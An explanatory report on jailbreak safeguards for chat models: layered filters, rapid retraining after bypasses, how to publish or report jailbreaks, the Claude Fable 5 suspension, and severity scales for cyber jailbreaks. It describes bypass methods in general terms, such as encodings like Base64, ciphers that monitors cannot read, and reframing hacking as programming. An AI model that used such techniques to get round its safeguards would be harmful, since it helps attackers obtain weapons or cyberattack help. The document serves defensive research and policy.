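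Outside evidence on these safeguards is mostly favourable but limited. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 fixed combinations. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the cyber safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after launch, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

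### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used its leaderboard tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list includes encodings but leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Timm and colleagues say that failing shows a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, though passing doesn't prove that the model is secure.

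To meet the standard, FAR.AI recommends several layers of protection:

- Monitor the model's reasoning and its internal activations.
- Use independent input and output filters that understand common encodings, structured data and text in images, and that consider the whole conversation.
- Train the model so that a user's message can't override the developer's safety rules.
- Test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single techniques.

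These recommendations come from published defences and FAR.AI's experience of attacking models. The report includes no tests that remove one layer at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes. It describes the measures as a low-cost way to reach the standard, but says the strongest safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing. A company could probably install the layers quickly and still need a long time to make them work well.

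### Retraining a filter after a bypass

A provider doesn't have to anticipate every encoding if it can respond quickly to new ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to do this with very few examples. When someone discovers a jailbreak, a language model writes many more in the same style but about other harmful subjects. The provider then retrains its input filter on these and on harmless requests.

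The researchers tried this with six kinds of attack and generated 1,000 variations of each. After they had seen one example of each kind, the retrained filter reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions it hadn't seen. For the one attack that used encodings, they trained the filter on two simple encodings and tested it on a third. Both factors are averages over all six attacks and three chat models, so the result for a new encoding alone may be better or worse.

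Retraining the filter had little effect on harmless users, because the researchers adjusted it to keep its refusal rate about the same. However, the harmless training examples and the harmless test requests came from the same collection of conversations, which probably made the filter look a little better than it would on unfamiliar traffic.

How quickly a filter adapts also varies with the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its filter needed a median of 2 training updates to reach its best performance against a new jailbreak, but some jailbreaks took as many as 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that was retrained six times on failures found in live traffic.

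Anthropic used rapid response on Fable 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cyber safeguards. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques that a determined attacker might try.

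A provider can respond to a bypass only after someone notices it. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, when it has more time to examine the answers. This assumption is reasonable for a role-play jailbreak in English. If both the request and the answer are in a cipher that no monitor can read, the exchange may never become a training example.

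### When layers multiply

Suppose a service has three safeguards and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that 5 per cent of attacks use an encoding that none of the safeguards can recognise. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, so each must miss about 5.3 per cent of the other attacks. The chance that all three miss an attack becomes:

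0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or 50 in 1,000

Tests of each safeguard alone would give the same 10 per cent in both cases, yet the second service lets through 50 times as many attacks. An attacker who discovers the encoding can then use it every time, and the combined miss rate for that person is close to 100 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

Safeguards often share a weakness because they have a common origin. A company may build its input and output classifiers from similar models and train them on the same examples. If neither those examples nor the chat model's refusal training included a particular cipher, a request and answer in that cipher could get past both classifiers and the model's own refusals. Account monitoring might not help, because it often depends on the other safeguards to flag something.

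On a sample where attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time against refusal training alone, Sharma and colleagues found that adding an input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. If it would also stop three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier catches, the two fail independently. If it would stop a larger share of those, such as 95 per cent, then attacks that get past one classifier are more likely to get past the other.

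The same researchers estimate how well their safeguards would protect against a long project by multiplying probabilities. They assume a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. They describe this as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption, because whoever had one could use it at every step.

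Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they examine different things. This is the main argument for combining a probe with a classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues support it with their finding that the errors of the two overlap less. How a service connects the two also matters. In Anthropic's final system, the classifier checks only what the probe sends it, so an attack that the probe misses gets through even if the classifier would have caught it.

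For example, if the probe catches 95 per cent of attacks and the classifier confirms 95 per cent of those, the system stops about 90 per cent. Running both on everything and blocking whatever either one flagged would stop 99.75 per cent if their failures were independent, but it would use far more computing power and refuse many more harmless requests. In Anthropic's trial, the probe flagged 5.5 per cent of traffic, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those exchanges ended in a refusal.

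## Publishing tests and reporting bypasses without arming attackers

Anyone who discovers that an encoding gets past a model's safeguards has to decide what to publish and whom to tell first. Full details would help the developer fix the weakness and let other researchers check the result, but they would also let anyone use the bypass. Security researchers have faced the same choice with ordinary software for decades, but it is harder with chat models because many developers don't accept jailbreak reports and nobody can repair copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

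### What a test can release

A test of a model's safeguards produces several kinds of material, and the tester can publish some of them without the others.

| Material | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that a bypass exists | A warning, and a reason to look for it | Encouragement, but no method |
| The category of technique | An idea of which safeguard to strengthen | Fewer possibilities to try |
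| Aggregate scores | Comparisons between models and over time | A guide to the weakest model |
| Code for running the test | Replication, and tests of newer models | An automated search that they don't have to build |
| Exact prompts | Training examples for filters, and a way to check a fix | A bypass that is ready to use |
| Harmful outputs | Evidence that experts can check | The harmful help itself, without a jailbreak |

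Naming the encoding that bypassed a model can give away much of the method. Base64, for example, is a public standard, so a reader who learns that it worked on a particular model may not need to see the prompt. An attacker who learns that role play worked still has to write a story, and there are thousands of possible ones. Testers can avoid revealing which encoding worked by reporting one score for all encodings together, but developers then learn less about which ones to fix.

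Harmful outputs are the easiest material to withhold, because researchers can show in other ways that a jailbroken model gives useful answers. For example, Nikolić and colleagues used mathematics questions, whose answers anyone can check and publish.

### The case for publishing

Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know how the first team ran it. Souly and colleagues repeated a published test of a jailbreak that used a little-spoken language and found that the reported success rate was badly overstated. Publishing test methods can therefore correct exaggerated claims about a danger as well as reveal new dangers.

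Publication plausibly also puts pressure on developers, because a company can ignore a private email more easily than a public ranking that its customers read. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't yet confirm this, because a second edition would have to show that the weaker models had improved.

Published test results also help buyers. A library choosing a model for its help desk can't run thousands of jailbreaks itself, and a developer's own tests are hard to compare with a competitor's. Publishing scores on a common test, with the models named, gives the library a way to compare them.

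### The case for holding back

Suppose a researcher finds a bypass for a hosted model and the provider needs 14 days to fix it. Attackers have two weeks to use the prompt if she publishes it immediately, but if she waits 90 days, the prompt no longer works by the time they read it.

Somebody else may find the same bypass while a researcher waits to publish it. If the chance of that were 2 per cent a week (an invented figure), it would be about 4 per cent over two weeks, 23 per cent over 13 weeks and 65 per cent over a year. A short delay adds little risk and gives the provider time to act, but a long delay protects nobody if the provider does nothing.

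Delaying publication of a bypass for an open-weight model gives hosting companies time to add filters, which matters most for applications that rely on the model's own refusals. The delay can't protect copies that people have already downloaded, and even a new version may have the same weakness, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

Researchers may also create a jailbreak without realising it. In 2025, a researcher generating training data for safety monitors found that one of his prompts, with minor changes, was a universal jailbreak for several companies' models. He later published the test results and a broad description but not the prompt. If he had released his data-generation tool before noticing this, he would have released most of the jailbreak too. Teams should therefore check what else their research code could do before publishing it, even if they wrote it to make models safer.

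The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has experts check all its material on AI and cyber threats for information that could help attackers before releasing it, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. Such a review can catch dangerous details, but companies with an interest in the result control this one.

### What testers have chosen to release

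The GAO withheld its prompts, which let it warn Congress and the public without publishing a working jailbreak but prevents outside researchers from repeating the test. OpenAI could still rerun many of the requests, so a tester can withhold prompts from the public while leaving them available to the developer.

FAR.AI released more, including scores and costs for each model, though not the names of the techniques that worked best. The ranking tells attackers which model to try first, and FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, warns that someone refused by one model can move to another. Still, naming the models probably helps defenders more, because an attacker could find the weakest by trying all four, while most customers and officials couldn't.

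Gray Swan publishes each model's results and the method behind each benchmark, and lets others reuse the results under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the company. It keeps the test items secret, which would make sense even if they were harmless, because a model trained on the exact questions could pass the test and still be just as easy to jailbreak with new ones.

A tester can also publish only some of the prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of safeguards for national security and public safety, has 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, of which 500 are public. Researchers can examine the public prompts, and Scale AI can use the private ones to check for contamination, since a model that does much better on the public prompts may have been trained on them. Each adversarial prompt also has a harmless counterpart, so the benchmark can reveal a model that scores well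 only because it refuses everything. The drawback is that anyone can get the public prompts, so this approach would be a poor choice for working universal jailbreaks.

Unlike FAR.AI, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, removed the names of the systems it tested from its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. It reports that three systems earned a grade of "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent". Withholding the names stops attackers from using the results to pick a target, but it also stops customers from using them to choose a product, and no company has to answer for a bad grade.

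The most useful compromise would be to publish each named model's scores for the whole family of encodings and for harmless encoded requests, and to send the exact prompts to the developers. This works only if the developers have a channel for receiving them.

### Missing reporting channels

In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak. Both have found universal jailbreaks and tried to report them, and the changes they propose would make their own work easier.

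According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties that pay researchers for reporting jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone who isn't accepted has no official way to send such a jailbreak to either company. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have had to rely on personal contacts, which most researchers don't have.

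Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which cover problems such as stolen company data or access to another user's account. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover more than reporting channels, which probably explains why Google DeepMind got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, even though those two accept some jailbreak reports.

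Google replies that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. It directs users to the feedback buttons in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but they couldn't describe the method that produced it, and Google didn't promise to act.

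They also dispute that a fix has to take so long, and Peng and colleagues' rapid response tests support them for individual jailbreaks. Google is right that a quick fix doesn't remove the underlying weakness, since a filter retrained on one cipher may miss the next. But this is a poor reason to refuse the report, because training a filter to catch even one cipher requires an example of it.

SpaceXAI tells researchers to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing more can't know whether it is safe to publish.

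The essay suggests that companies may stay silent for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Its evidence that companies worry about liability is OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's initial support shows that at least one developer cared about liability, but not that any developer ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

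Researchers face legal risks. Trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use, and companies' promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

### Confidentiality terms

Both bug bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's NDA bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, while OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

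Some confidentiality is necessary. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak for biological weapons before the company can block it, someone may use it. The usual practice in software security is an embargo of a few months, during which the researcher can share the flaw privately with other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that an indefinite NDA goes beyond what safety requires and mainly protects the company's reputation.

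The restriction on telling other companies may matter more than the one on publishing. Jailbreaks often work on several developers' models, and those that use a standard encoding are especially likely to, because many models learn to read it from similar web text. Under the current terms, a researcher who reports such a bypass to OpenAI might not be allowed to warn Google.

Strict terms can also drive researchers away. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, Hacker News commenters objected that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their reports. One commenter who was interested in the work thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". People who decline to sign may keep their jailbreaks to themselves or post them on social media, as many already do. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak has a reason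 to sell it on the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers at any time. Of the materials in the table above, the finding and the category would eventually become public.

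### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

The company that receives a report usually decides how serious it is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. It has an incentive to grade the report low, because admitting to a universal jailbreak would damage its reputation. Two companies may also grade the same jailbreak differently. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers, yet Gleave writes that companies still contest the severity of its reports, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

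The researcher who finds a jailbreak also has an incentive to call it severe, because a severe jailbreak brings more attention, and often more money, than a minor one. Neither side is a good judge of severity. In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak led to a leading model being taken offline.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a restricted version of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from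 the model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model in this way.

Anthropic described the jailbreak as potential, narrow and non-universal, and said it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. No outside body had both the evidence and the authority to settle the disagreement.

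Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the Amazon researchers had reworded a security exercise as ordinary programming work. If so, the bypass used plain English rather than an encoding. Techzine also reports that less capable models, including the already publicly available open model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws when given the same request. It therefore agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, though it admitted knowing few details. The comparison with other models came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result.

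According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 had already disclosed a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute took hours to develop it for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks by AI agents. The disclosure included the finding and the effort involved but not the method.

Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks and returned with a new classifier and a wider safety margin. Techzine suggests the episode also led OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages. The export ban was a crude response to a bypass that might have given attackers nothing new, and it cut off every legitimate user, though the government may have been right to worry about a report it couldn't quickly check.

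### New ways to report

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme is much more open than the company's weapons bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

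Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why the cyber channel is open while the weapons channel is closed. The timing supports them, but another, better reason is that a leaked biological answer could stay dangerous much longer, because companies can patch the software that a cyberattack exploits but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen.

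The same encoding can produce results that belong in different reporting channels. If a researcher finds that one cipher gets Fable 5 to help with both hacking and biology, she could report the hacking results through the open channel, but the biology results would belong in the confidential programme. If she has already signed that programme's NDA, it may be unclear whether she can still use the open channel.

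FLARE-AI could let researchers report a bypass to several companies through one channel. A coalition from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released it as open-source software in July 2026. It sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. The centre contacts the affected companies, helps them arrange fixes, and publishes an advisory when the embargo ends, so no single company can suppress the finding. However, FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and a developer that ignores emailed jailbreak reports can also ignore reports from the centre.

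Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. A report would pass through it in four steps:

1. The clearinghouse checks the identity of the person reporting and accepts the jailbreak, at any time of year.
2. It grades the jailbreak against a common standard, with specialists to judge whether the harmful answers are real.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and sets a limited embargo for the fix.
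4. When the embargo ends, it pays the finder from a fund supplied by the developers, helps with publication, and adds the case to public statistics on how long each company takes to fix jailbreaks.

Such statistics would put pressure on slow companies without revealing any prompts. The clearinghouse could also host shared examples, so that developers could use a cipher discovered on one model to train filters for the others. But a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would be very attractive to thieves, so the clearinghouse would have to store as little as possible and delete prompts that developers no longer needed.

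CNAS proposes a similar process inside the US government, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants of it on other companies' models, assess the risk and authorise publication. The government could order a response that an independent body could only request. But researchers may not want to give an intelligence agency a working bypass or let it decide what they can publish. Researchers outside the United States would probably find an independent clearinghouse easier to accept.

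Both proposals depend on a common way of grading jailbreaks, which the industry has only begun to write.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, prepared with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

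The grader scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

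Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak could give even expert hackers new abilities but take great skill with language models to use, or it could be easy to use but give experts no new abilities. Wrong answers lower the capability gain, because an attacker needs expertise to tell them from correct ones.

If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

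The total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but never lower. Two of Anthropic's reasons for raising it could apply to encodings. One is that the jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch, as the ability to read Base64 might. The other is that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others, and FAR.AI's attacks combine encodings with other jailbreaks.

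The rule about capability gain also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. If weaker models really could find the same flaws, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline might have been only a CJS-0. The rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm, but the rating depends on which other tools the grader counts. If the grader includes a rival's model that is easy to jailbreak, a bypass of Fable 5 looks less serious. Two badly protected models could then each make the other's jailbreaks look harmless. An independent grader would have less reason to choose a convenient comparison.

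### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

The Frontier Model Forum released a framework for grading cyber jailbreaks in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 21 December. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that if a problem will never be completely solved, organisations need a common scale to decide which instances to address first.

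The Forum's framework scores each of four components from 0 to 3. Kumari's *Explained* describes them in much the same terms as Anthropic's four questions: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two measure severity, and the other two measure how likely someone is to use the jailbreak.

Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating, because simply adding the scores can rank jailbreaks misleadingly. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three criteria, while another scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. The first totals 10 and the second only 6, even though the first is easy to use but gives attackers little, while the second gives them a serious new ability that takes effort to get. A ceiling on the first rating and a floor under the second can reverse the ranking.

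### Rating an encoding bypass

In the invented example below, a researcher gets a hosted model to look for weaknesses in web software by writing the requests in a standard text encoding. The scores are also invented, and show how a grader might apply the Forum's four components.

| Component | What the researcher found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model finds a few weaknesses that free scanners miss, but a third of its reports are wrong | 1 |
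| Capability scope | The bypass works on several kinds of web weakness but not on malware | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | A free converter encodes the request in a second | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Published lists of jailbreak techniques include the encoding | 3 |

The grader starts with capability gain by comparing the encoded answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere. The comparison has to use the model's answers under the jailbreak, because the encoding may have made them worse. Here a beginner couldn't tell the real weaknesses from the false ones, and an expert would save only a little time, so a score of 1 seems fair.

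To score scope, the grader needs tests on tasks beyond the one the researcher first tried. The bypass works on several, so it scores 2. Both ease scores are at the maximum, as they often will be for standard encodings. A cipher the researcher invented and kept secret would score much lower for ease of discovery.

The scores add up to 9 out of 12, which is high, but a capability gain of only 1 caps the bypass's rating below the highest levels. The provider should fix it, but should first fix any jailbreak that gives expert attackers something new.

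Now suppose the provider releases a stronger model that reads the encoding perfectly and finds weaknesses that no other tool can. The researcher's method hasn't changed, but the capability gain rises to 3, and the floor keeps the rating high. Six months later, an open-weight model can do the same work without a jailbreak, and the gain falls again. A rating therefore needs a date and a model name, and the provider should repeat it after each major release.

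Under Anthropic's draft, the bypass would also meet the first threshold, because its capability gain is above zero. A grader could then raise the level if the provider had no prospect of a quick fix. Raising it would be reasonable if the guard couldn't read the encoding, but harder to defend if the provider could install a standard decoder the same day.

### What a cyber-only scale leaves out

The same encoding might also get a model to help with a pathogen, a bomb or a fraud. Neither scale would cover this, since both rate only cyber jailbreaks. A provider that relied on the cyber rating alone could give the hypothetical bypass low priority even while people were using it to get much more dangerous help in biology. The bomb plans that the GAO obtained and the explosives advice that former Boko Haram members described would have no rating.

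Extending the scales to biology would require a different way to assess capability gain, as well as new examples. A grader can run attack code on an isolated network to see whether it works, but nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen that way. Graders would have to rely on expert judgement and on slow, expensive trials such as Hong and colleagues'. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that graders draw on existing standards where they exist, such as BioTIER for biology.

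CNAS's proposed assessment covers all domains and weighs whether a jailbreak works across several of them, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. It also considers depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an AI agent's extended task. Assessing depth would be useful for ciphers because the biology agent that Anthropic's researchers tested often slipped back into plain text.

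0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, another scoring system that isn't limited to cyber, counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. The Forum's and Anthropic's scales measure what a jailbreak can do and how easy it is to use, but not how many companies' models it works on. When a jailbreak uses a standard encoding that most large models can read, the number of companies affected may be the main reason to tell every developer at once.
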